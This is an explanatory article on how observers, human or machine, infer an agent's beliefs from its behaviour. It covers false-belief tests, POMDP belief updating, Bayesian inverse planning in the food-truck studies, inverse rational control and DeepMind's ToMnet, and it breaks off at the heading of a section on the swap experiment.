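# Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and training models to predict them

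## What it means to infer a belief from behaviour

Belief inference means working out what an agent takes to be true from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the observer may be a person or a trained model. People do this constantly. For example, a man who pats his pockets at his front door presumably thinks his keys are in one of them. Psychologists study the skill as part of "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines.

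The best-known test of the skill is the Sally-Anne test. A child watches a short scene in which Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the chocolate in a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the chocolate. Children tend not to answer correctly until they are four. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original puppet-play version in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified it for children with autism. These children did worse than children of the same mental age who were typically developing or had Down's syndrome.

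The test depends on Sally being wrong. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this reasoning to 1978 commentaries by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others on a paper about chimpanzees. If Anne had left the chocolate in the basket, a child with no notion of minds could still predict that Sally would go there, because that is where the chocolate is. When a belief is true, the state of the world predicts the action as well as the belief does, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the observer has represented the belief. Predicting from the belief and predicting from the world give different answers only when the belief is false or missing. Likewise, a trained network that predicts well-informed agents almost perfectly may have learned nothing about what they believe.

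Bloom and German have doubts about the test because it requires more than an understanding of beliefs. A child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and grasp that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version with no beliefs in it, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. (Older autistic children pass the photograph version and still fail Sally-Anne, so their difficulty does seem to lie with beliefs.) Passing the test is therefore much more informative than failing it. Cases where someone lacks knowledge, rather than holding a false belief, can also be revealing. In a 1996 experiment that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there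 and so didn't know where it was.

### Belief as a probability

Sally's belief is all or nothing, but most formal work treats belief as a matter of degree. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and they still disagree about whether ordinary all-or-nothing belief reduces to credence (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025, *Belief*).

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent acting in a world it sees only in part. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a robot lost in an office building where many corridors look alike. The world is in some state $s$. When the agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, which depends only on the present state and action (the "Markov" property). A reward function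 $R(s,a)$ specifies how good each action is in each state. The agent never sees the state itself, but receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(s',a,o)$ and must rely on that and its memory. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, meaning what the agent has perceived so far. Its internal states are the activations, stored data or neural activity that carry this memory.

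*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, an observer network trained on actions alone. The observer is given the full state of the world and every action, but not the agent's rewards, policy or parameters. The paper treats rewards and field of view as properties of the agent rather than the world, so two agents in the same maze can want different things and see different amounts of the maze. Like the child watching Sally, the observer therefore knows more about the world than the agent does, but much less about the agent.

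Kaelbling and colleagues define the agent's belief state $b$ as a probability distribution over the states of the world: each $b(s)$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for how the action may have changed the state. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation, and the denominator rescales the result so that it sums to 1.

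Take an object hidden in one of two boxes, left or right, and an agent with a sensor that points to the correct box 80% of the time. Using the sensor moves nothing, so the sum just returns the old belief. The agent starts at 0.5 for the left box and the sensor points left:

$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

A second reading of "left" starts from 0.8:

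$$b''(\text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

A reading of "right" at this point would return the agent's belief to 0.8. It can forget the individual readings, because a correctly computed belief state already contains all the information in the agent's history about the current state of the world.

False beliefs can arise here in two ways. First, the evidence may be misleading. If the object is on the right, the sensor will still point left twice in a row 4% of the time, and the agent will then assign 94% probability to the wrong box without having made any mistake. Second, the agent may have a wrong world model, that is, a wrong picture of how the world works and what its actions cause. Sally assumes that chocolates stay where people put them, so in her $T$ nothing moves while she is out. Kaelbling and colleagues rule out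 the second case by assuming that the agent computes with a correct model. An observer of real agents cannot assume that, and cannot tell from a single search in the wrong box which of the two caused it.

Actions also reveal an agent's belief state only coarsely. In the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. Listening brings a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent has one move left, it should open a door only when it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, and otherwise listen. An observer who sees it listen learns only that it puts the probability of the tiger being behind the left door somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent would listen whether that probability was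 0.5 or 0.85. The thresholds also depend on the rewards and penalties, so the observer needs some idea of what the agent wants. Similarly, in Leslie's (2000) account, predicting what Sally will do requires knowing both her desire for the object and her belief about where it is.

When the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy for an agent that starts at even odds is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. (If listening is only 65% reliable, the required lead rises to five.) An agent can follow this rule by keeping a running tally, without representing any probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a scheme a plan graph. An observer of the game cannot tell this agent from one that recomputes $b$ after every sound, because both open the same doors at the same moments.

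### Three senses of "the agent's belief"

The tally-keeper shows that "the agent's belief" is less precise than the formula suggests. It can mean the belief that drives the agent's actions, the belief the agent would report, or the information that a decoder (a program trained to read internal states) could extract from the agent.

These can differ. Suppose a robot with the 80% sensor has received the readings left, left, right. Its memory holds all three, so a decoder could recover the correct probability for the left box, 0.8. But its search routine uses only the latest reading, so the robot goes to the right box, as if it gave that box 0.8. It also has a display that shows 0.5 for the left box, which comes from a separate calculation. There are then three candidates for the robot's belief about the left box, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and it is not obvious that one of them is the real one.

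In a milder case from an actual experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained simulated agents to state where the objects in their world were, through an output added for the purpose. They point out that these reports are "not *causal*" to the policy, because the agent does not consult its report before it moves. The reports and the actions are still likely to agree, since both come from the same internal state. People may deliberately hide what they believe, like the Muscovite in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong in 1937 and keeps quiet about it. What people say can also differ from what they believe without their knowing it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe how psychologists either ask people what they believe or use indirect measures such as reaction times, and how the attitudes that the indirect measures uncover can conflict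 with the ones people consciously endorse.

Information decoded from a system may not be a belief, because almost any complex system contains a great deal of information it never acts on. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for whether something decoded from a language model counts as a belief. Accuracy means that the decoded values tend to be true, and coherence means that the probabilities of related sentences fit together. Uniformity means that the representation is the same across different subjects, which would let researchers read off beliefs in areas where they have no answers to check against. Use means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. Coherence is a weak filter, since many internal structures can be expected to satisfy it approximately, and accuracy is not enough alone either. The robot's record of its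 readings would do well on both but fail on use, because the search routine uses only the last entry.

### Two views of what a belief is

Which of the three an observer should look for depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have long disagreed about that. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) ties belief to prediction through the "intentional stance", a strategy for predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, the observer credits the agent with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. A false belief needs a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. Sally, for example, correctly remembers putting the chocolate in the basket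 and correctly thinks that nobody has told her otherwise.

For Dennett, to believe that the tiger is on the left is just for that belief to appear in the most predictive interpretation of the agent. The obvious objection is that this standard counts too many things as believers. A lectern, for example, is perfectly predictable as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that treating a lectern as a rational agent adds nothing, since everyone already knew what it would do, whereas treating people, animals and computers this way is often the only practical method of predicting them. A harder problem is that two interpretations might predict an agent about equally well. Dennett accepts this, and holds that there may then be no fact about which set of beliefs the agent has. He expects the problem to be negligible in practice for systems as complex as people. He borrows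 an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings that both make sense. In statistical terms, the question is whether beliefs are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine them uniquely. Dennett's optimism is a conjecture about rich and varied behaviour, so it gives an observer who has seen an agent do only one task little reason to expect a unique interpretation.

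The rival view, representationalism, holds that a belief is a representation stored in the agent that has the belief's content and helps cause the agent's behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. It can easily account for beliefs that never show in behaviour, such as the Muscovite's, or a homebody's belief that there is at least one church in Nice. It is harder to reconcile with the case of Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves in every way as people do. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due on April 15, whatever is or is not inside his head.

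The two views set different standards for a correct inference. For Dennett, an observer is right about a belief if it is part of the interpretation that best predicts the agent's behaviour. Looking inside the agent may explain why that interpretation works, but cannot show that it is wrong. For a representationalist, the observer is right only if the agent contains a state that has that content and functions as a belief. Behaviour is then evidence of that state, and an attribution can predict every action and still be mistaken. In the tiger example, if Dennett is right, the tally-keeper believes whatever the probability-calculating agent believes. A representationalist who requires a stored probability will deny this, but one who requires only an inner state that tracks the tiger and guides the choice of door may accept it.

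The difference between the two agents can matter in practice. Suppose both learn that their hearing has become less reliable. The one that calculates can work out that it needs a longer lead before it opens a door, while the tally-keeper keeps opening at two unless someone rewrites its rule. Their internal states now lead to different behaviour, although watching the original game would not have revealed the difference. Dennett's standard can take account of this, provided that "best predicts" covers situations the observer has not yet seen. On either view, an observer's score on familiar situations is weaker evidence than it looks.

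### Belief labels and auxiliary training

One way to get an observer to infer beliefs is to train it to predict belief labels, which record what an agent believed at a given moment. This can be done through auxiliary training, in which a network learns another prediction task alongside its main one. For example, a network trained mainly to predict actions might also learn to predict belief labels. The extra output that predicts the belief is called a belief head. An agent can have a belief head that predicts its own beliefs, and an observer can have one that predicts the agent's.

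Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their observer on belief labels taken from the simulated agents' own reports. They concede that the method relies on access to other minds that is much scarcer outside a simulation, but suggest that people's knowledge of their own mental states, though biased and noisy, might be rich enough to learn from. The choice of labels determines which of the three senses of belief the observer learns. An observer trained on reports learns to predict reports, so with an agent like the robot above, it could predict every report correctly and still be wrong about which box the robot will go to.

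## The food-truck experiments, which infer beliefs by assuming rational planning

An observer can infer an agent's beliefs without belief labels if it starts with a theory of how beliefs lead to actions. Planning works out what an agent should do given its beliefs and desires. Inverse planning works back from the agent's actions to the beliefs and desires that would have made those actions reasonable. Bayesian theory of mind makes this idea precise by modelling the agent as a planner in a POMDP and using Bayes' rule to infer its beliefs and desires.

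*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) illustrates the difficulty of inferring beliefs from behaviour with the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Presumably he wants a book and falsely believes that the library is open. But he might be almost certain that it is closed, and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the drop box. Many pairs of beliefs and desires could explain the same walk, and a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so the observer has to infer the two together.

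### What the walker sees and what he wants

The experiments use a simpler story, in which a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his door, but a building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

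People who watch this as an animation conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene. The first half of the walk suggests that he hoped for something he liked more than Korean food and thought he had a fair chance of finding it. When he turns away from the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck is the only one he could have been hoping for.

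In the model, the campus is a grid and the student sees everything in his line of sight, in all directions. His belief state assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of trucks, and he updates it by Bayes' rule as new parts of the campus come into view. The model also allows a small chance that he overlooks something in plain sight. He loses 1 point for each step, and eating at a truck earns him a reward that depends on how much he likes it. The observer is given the layout and the student's path, but not the three rewards or the student's initial beliefs.

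A made-up case shows how the planner trades these off. Suppose the Korean truck is 3 steps away and worth 40 points to the student, so going straight there earns him 37. The far spot is 15 steps away, and going to look and then coming back to the Korean truck takes 25 steps in all. If the Mexican truck is worth 100 points to him and he gives it probability $p$ of being there, he should go and look when

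$$p(100-15) + (1-p)(40-25) > 37,$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 0.31. If the Mexican truck is worth only 60 points to him, $p$ has to be above about 0.73. An observer who sees him go around the building can therefore conclude that he either likes Mexican food a great deal or is fairly sure of finding it.

### The formula, and how much depends on the noise

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, set out the full inference, which also covers "percepts", meaning what the agent sees. For a single action $A$ in a situation $S$, the agent starts with belief $B_0$, has percept $P$, updates to belief $B_1$ and acts on that belief and its desires $D$. The observer computes

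$$\Pr(B_0,B_1,D,P,S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S).$$

The first factor after the proportionality sign is the planner, which gives the probability that an agent with a given belief and given desires would take the action. The next two describe what the agent sees and how it updates its beliefs. The last is the prior, or how plausible each combination was before the agent moved. In short, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the action. For a whole path, the observer repeats the calculation at each step.

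If the planner always took the best action, a single misstep would rule out every hypothesis. The model therefore assumes a noisily rational agent, which usually takes the best action and sometimes a worse one:

$$\Pr(a \mid b,D) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(b,a')}}$$

Here $Q(b,a)$ is the total reward, minus costs, that an agent with belief state $b$ can expect if it takes action $a$ and plans well afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how random the agent's choices are. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts completely at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the best action.

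Take a walker who passes a visible truck to check a hidden spot. To keep the numbers small, suppose that there is only one other truck he might be looking for, and that he either wants it or doesn't, and either thinks it is there or doesn't. That makes four hypotheses, and the observer gives each a prior of 0.25. Suppose that a walker who wants the other truck and thinks it is there would go and check with probability 0.9. If he wants it but doubts that it is there, the probability is 0.2. If he doesn't want it, it is 0.1 whatever he thinks. The priors are equal and cancel out, so the first hypothesis gets

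$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2+0.1+0.1} \approx 0.69,$$

and the others get about 0.15, 0.08 and 0.08. Adding the two hypotheses in which he thinks the truck is there gives 0.77.

The likelihoods depend on the assumed noise, which is set by $\beta$. When the only options are to check or not check, the odds of checking are $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much better checking is. Halving $\beta$ takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and the four likelihoods become 0.75, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.25. Doubling $\beta$ squares the odds, and the likelihoods become 0.99, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01.

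| Hypothesis about the walker | β halved | Original β | β doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the truck, thinks it is there | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Wants the truck, doubts it is there | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't want it, thinks it is there | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Doesn't want it, doubts it is there | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| **Total: thinks it is there** | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| **Total: wants it** | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

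The walker takes the same path in all three columns, yet the probability that he thinks the truck is there ranges from 0.63 to 0.93. One short walk gives very little evidence of how noisy he is, so the observer has to get $\beta$ from another source.

The desire is also inferred with more certainty than the belief in every column. A walker who doesn't want the truck behaves the same whether or not he thinks it is there, so his actions carry no information about that belief. The inferred probability of the belief would stay at 0.5 given in advance that he didn't want the truck, and would be 0.82 under the original $\beta$ given that he did.

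### How well the model matches human observers

In the 2011 experiment, participants watched animations of such walks. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the hidden spot when he set out. Baker and colleagues analysed 16 people's ratings of the 54 animations, out of 78, that ran to the end of the walk. They excluded the others, which stopped halfway, because many participants found them confusing. The model's predictions correlated with the average human ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none).

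The 2017 paper reports 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, across 73 scenarios and 16 people. It appears to be a fuller analysis of the 2011 data, because the design, the 78 original scenarios and the numbers of men and women all match, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. This time Baker and colleagues kept the unfinished walks and dropped five scenarios in which the path made no sense for any combination of beliefs and desires.

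They also tested three simpler models against the same ratings:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The first two alternatives fail on beliefs because an observer that assumes the agent knows everything cannot attribute a false belief, and one that assumes walking is free cannot treat a long detour as a sign of confidence. The last row is more of a problem for the theory, since a formula that uses only which spot the agent moves toward predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. The formula had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within them. Still, the belief ratings in this experiment do not show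 on their own that people invert a planner. The evidence for that has to come from the desire ratings and a second experiment.

In the second experiment, participants could not see where the food was and had to work it out from the agent's path. There were three carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, one in each of three halls to the north, west and east. The agent preferred them in that order, and either of the first two might be closed. Suppose the agent looks into the north hall, goes on to the west hall, and then comes back to eat in the north. The best explanation is that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart was in the west but closed. If the Afghani cart had not been in the west, the agent would have gone on to check the east. Across 19 paths and 176 participants, the full model's correlation with people's judgements of where the carts were was 0.91, against 0.61 for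 motion cues. The test shows that an observer can learn about parts of the world it cannot see by inferring what someone else has seen. But the participants rated the locations of the carts, so the test provides less evidence about how people infer false beliefs.

In both papers, beliefs were harder to predict than desires. In 2011, Baker and colleagues suggested that this is because a person's hand moves toward the glass she wants, but no movement shows so directly what she believes is in it. Belief ratings also depended more on the details of the scene. For example, how far the student had to walk to see the hidden spot affected how sure people thought he was.

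These numbers measure how closely the model matches the average opinion of the people watching, not whether it gets a walker's belief right. The walker was a shape on a screen following a path that the experimenters had laid out, so it had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also chose $\beta$ to fit the participants' opinions. If the model and the participants made the same mistake about real walkers, the correlations would be just as high. Baker and colleagues made this point in 2017. They argued that people may well plan efficiently when they walk to get food, but that observers could also assume efficient planning in settings where people plan badly. The model would then correctly describe how people infer what others are thinking, but it would be a poor method for finding out what those others actually think.

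Paths like the five they dropped would matter more outside the laboratory. In each, the student took a longer route when a shorter one would have served him better whatever he believed or wanted. In the 2011 analysis, such paths accounted for most of the model's largest disagreements with the participants. Real people take longer routes for many reasons, such as avoiding a colleague, but a model that includes only trucks can explain the detour only as noise or as the result of a belief about trucks.

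### Inverse rational control

Testing whether inverse planning recovers an agent's actual beliefs requires an agent whose beliefs are known, and Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) built one in *Inverse Rational Control*. They also tried to infer more than the food-truck model does. In that model, the student may be wrong about which truck is where, but never about how the world works. Inverse rational control allows the agent's world model to be wrong, assumes the agent plans rationally given that model, and tries to infer the model's errors along with the agent's rewards.

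Pitkow describes the method in an interview, Cashin-Garbutt's *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (2021). The experimenter takes a family of artificial agents, each with the best policy for a slightly different world, and gives them all the task that the animal faced. The animal presumably has the same preferences as the agent whose behaviour best matches its own, and assumes it is in the world for which that agent's policy is best. The experimenter can then look up what that agent believes at any moment and attribute the belief to the animal.

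The test task has two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears in each at random, and a coloured light on each box is an unreliable clue to whether it contains food. The agent can wait, walk between the boxes, or press a button to open one. Pressing the button reduces the agent's reward by 0.3 of a food reward and each move reduces it by 0.2, while resting at a point between the boxes adds 0.2.

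Wu and colleagues gave their simulated agent wrong assumptions. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose the agent has just emptied the first box, and leave the lights aside. After two steps it will give food a probability of

$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.34,$$

where the correct figure is 0.27. If it stays away for a long time, its probability settles at 0.67, while the correct one settles at 0.75. So the agent comes back too hopeful at first and too doubtful later.

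The observer had 5,000 time steps of the agent's actions and the evidence the agent received. It knew the structure of the task but not the agent's assumed probabilities or costs. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the agent's changing beliefs from the current guess about its assumptions and costs, and adjusting that guess to make the observed actions more probable. The estimated assumptions and costs were close to the true ones, and the estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's actual beliefs.

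The remaining errors offset each other. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated agent did, which should have made it open the boxes more, but its fitted cost of pressing the button was also higher. As in Harold's case, a mistake about desire masked a mistake about belief. When Wu and colleagues ran a new agent with the fitted values, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent its time in the same places and left similar gaps between button presses. They expect more data to shrink the errors, but the behaviour matched closely even with the beliefs and costs both somewhat off.

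The test was also easy in that the simulated agent was a noisily rational planner, as the method assumes, and the observer had access to the evidence the agent received. The result shows that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for an animal, which may not have seen the light at all.

### Looking for the inferred beliefs in the brain

Neural activity offers a further check on beliefs inferred from behaviour. If an animal has those beliefs, some of its brain activity should change with them. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes how to look for such activity. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow explains that the researchers compare how the modelled thoughts change over time with how the brain's representations of them change. If the two change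 in similar ways, the model has probably captured part of what the brain is computing.

The 2020 paper used simulated agents, with simulated neural activity, again in a foraging task. The method recovered the agents' world model and rewards from their behaviour, then used the neural activity to recover the dynamics by which they represented the task. In a real brain, the researcher also has to guess what form a belief takes. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that neurons might represent a probability directly, or its logarithm, or a set of samples, and that each possibility needs its own hypothesis. Failure to find a belief in neural activity could therefore mean that the inferred belief was wrong or that the researcher had looked for it in the wrong form.

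*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reports the first use of inverse rational control on data from real animals. Monkeys used a joystick to steer through a virtual space to a "firefly", a target that appeared only briefly. After it disappeared, they had to judge their own position from the visual motion around them. The relevant beliefs were the monkey's estimate of its position and its uncertainty about that estimate. The fitted model reproduced the monkeys' behaviour well. It also suggested that a monkey changed how much it relied on its senses when the joystick behaved unexpectedly, and that it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. There is no record of the monkeys' true beliefs to compare with the inferred ones, so these findings depend on the assumption of rational planning. Chen left the search for these beliefs in the monkeys' neural activity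 to future work.

Researchers have recorded signals of roughly the right kind in other animals. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (2024) recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they moved freely between sources of food. A compressed version of this activity predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true state of the task did. This is what we would expect if the monkeys, like Sally, act on their own picture of the world.

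A study of mice shows how choosing the wrong model can lead an observer to infer the wrong beliefs. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) examined what mice expected before they saw a stimulus. Their expectations were close to optimal, and signals of them appeared at every level of processing, from early visual areas to areas that control movement. But the mice based these expectations on their own previous actions, not on the previous stimuli. An observer that assumed they tracked the stimuli would have attributed slightly wrong expectations to them throughout. The interpretation of the signals is also disputed, since an "expectation" in a movement area could just be preparation to move. The paper argues that the label matters less than whether the signal behaves as an expectation should, for instance by predicting the mouse's choice when there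 is nothing to see.

### Can the assumption of rationality fail?

Pitkow defines rational as "optimal but for the wrong model", and says in the interview that researchers cannot assume animals are rational, although they often do. When behaviour looks irrational, the reason may be that nobody has yet found the assumptions under which it makes sense. This attitude is useful in a laboratory, where an unnatural task can make a sensible animal look foolish, but it also makes the method hard to refute. With enough freedom to adjust the agent's assumptions, preferences and noise, an observer can rationalise almost anything, and there are proofs that choices alone cannot test the assumption about how the agent plans. The food-truck and foraging models limit this problem by allowing only a few kinds of belief and desire, so the quality of their answers depends on which kinds they allow.

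Computation also limits them, because the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem for every hypothesis it considers, and exact planning in a POMDP is intractable in general. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) does much of this work in advance by training a collection of agents that covers the range of possible assumptions, which lets the method handle continuous movement. Its test also used a simulated agent with known assumptions.

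*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reduces computation by splitting the agent's belief into a separate set of probabilities for each object. With ten objects and ten possible places, that means 100 numbers instead of one for each of ten billion arrangements. However, separate probabilities cannot express the fact that two trucks never share a parking spot. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the basic inversion to learning from others, summing over every state the world might have been in so that the observer need not know the true one. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines the inversion with language models.

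A more radical approach drops the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, notes that ToMnet, the observer network trained on actions alone, handles larger problems without working out explicit rewards. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, from August 2026, drops the assumption of rationality in another way, by looking for a small set of internal states, with rules for moving between them, that reproduces what the agent does. The result is the same kind of device as the tally-keeper in the tiger problem.

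One of its test agents keeps a running total of the digits it receives, and picks action A if the total is even and B if it is odd. From 50 sequences of 100 steps each, the method reconstructed the agent's decision rule exactly, using three internal states: one for the first move, which is random, one for even totals and one for odd totals. The method recovered only whether the total was even or odd, because nothing else about the total affected the agent's behaviour. With a total of 214 instead of 212, for example, the agent would have made the same choices from then on.

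## ToMnet, an observer network trained on actions alone

ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2018, is a neural network that learns from observations of many agents to predict what each will do next. Training adjusts its weights when a prediction is wrong. Unlike inverse planning, ToMnet doesn't rely on a hand-written planner, and it isn't given the assumption that agents have beliefs or desires.

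Earlier work had already applied neural networks to false beliefs. Berthiaume (2013) used them to model how children come to pass false-belief tasks, and *Who is Mistaken?* (2016) trained a model to identify the mistaken characters in short illustrated stories. ToMnet added a way to learn about unfamiliar agents from their actions alone. Researchers still cite it for this, for example in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

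### Learning how to learn about an agent

In each round of training, ToMnet receives recordings of one unlabelled agent and has to predict what that agent will do in a new maze. Because the agents differ, the network has to learn how to infer what kind of agent produced a few recordings, rather than memorise one policy. This is called meta-learning. The network's weights come to encode what the agents have in common, which serves as a prior, and its summary of the recordings encodes what is particular to the current agent.

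A simple experiment shows how close this comes to Bayes' rule. Each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, whatever the maze looked like. The probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly they tend to be spread. If an observer has seen $n$ actions and $k$ of them were "left", the correct probability that the next one will be "left" is

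$$\frac{k+\alpha}{n+5\alpha}.$$

Suppose the observer has seen an agent make one move, to the left. In a population with $\alpha = 0.01$, where most agents nearly always do the same thing, the probability that the next move is also left is $1.01/1.05 \approx 0.96$. With $\alpha = 3$ it is $4/16 = 0.25$, barely above the 0.2 it was before the first move. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities for the population it had trained on, without being given the formula. It did worse on agents from other populations because its prior was wrong for them.

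In another experiment, the agents could see the whole maze and each preferred one of four objects. A fifth of them received a much larger penalty for each step, so they usually took the closest object. When an agent made a long trip to an orange object in one episode, ToMnet predicted that it would head for the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. When an agent took the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take something nearby. People reason similarly about the student who walks past the Korean truck.

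### The three parts of the network

The *character net* reads an agent's past episodes (four in the experiments below), turns each into a list of eight numbers, and adds the lists together. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) criticises this design because compressing an agent's whole history into one list loses rare events from long ago.

The *mental-state net* reads the current episode so far and outputs a grid the size of the maze, with 32 numbers for each square, so it has room to record where things were earlier. Its designers named it for what they hoped it would do, but nothing in the training requires it to store beliefs.

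The *prediction net* combines both outputs with the current state of the maze. It predicts the agent's next action, which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode, and which squares it will occupy. The prediction about squares is a "successor representation", a weighted map of the agent's future positions. A visit $k$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. Each square's score is the total weight of the agent's visits to it before the episode ends, rescaled so that all the scores sum to 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a visit three steps from now has an eighth of the weight of a visit now. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it has about 97%, so the map covers most of the rest of the episode.

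Rabinowitz and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing the character net, the mental-state net or both. They used three kinds of trained agent: blind ones, ones that could see the squares around them but had no memory, and ones with both sight and memory. The loss for actions is $-\log \hat\pi(a)$, where $\hat\pi(a)$ is the probability that the observer gave to the action the agent actually took. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among the five actions gives $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. These are the losses on agents that the observer had not met in training:

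| Observer | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 1.12 corresponds to giving the true action a probability of about 0.33 (as a geometric average), and a loss of 0.73 to about 0.48. The character net helps most, especially in predicting which objects an agent will consume, since that depends largely on which one it prefers. The full network also relies heavily on the character net's output. Replacing an agent's character summary with another agent's raised the action loss to 1.69, which is worse than giving every action equal probability. Doing the same with the mental-state summary raised the loss only to 1.20.

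These losses provide little evidence about beliefs. The current episode can also reveal whether an agent is blind or which object it likes, so some of the mental-state net's contribution is information about character. The losses are also averaged over ordinary moves, and an agent with true beliefs can be predicted from the state of the world alone.

The experiments show that the network can learn about agents without a hand-built theory of them. When the researchers limited how much information the character summary could hold, the agents with sight but no memory fell into two groups, which the researchers had not noticed before. One group explored the maze by keeping a wall on the right, and the other by keeping it on the left.

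### The swap experiment

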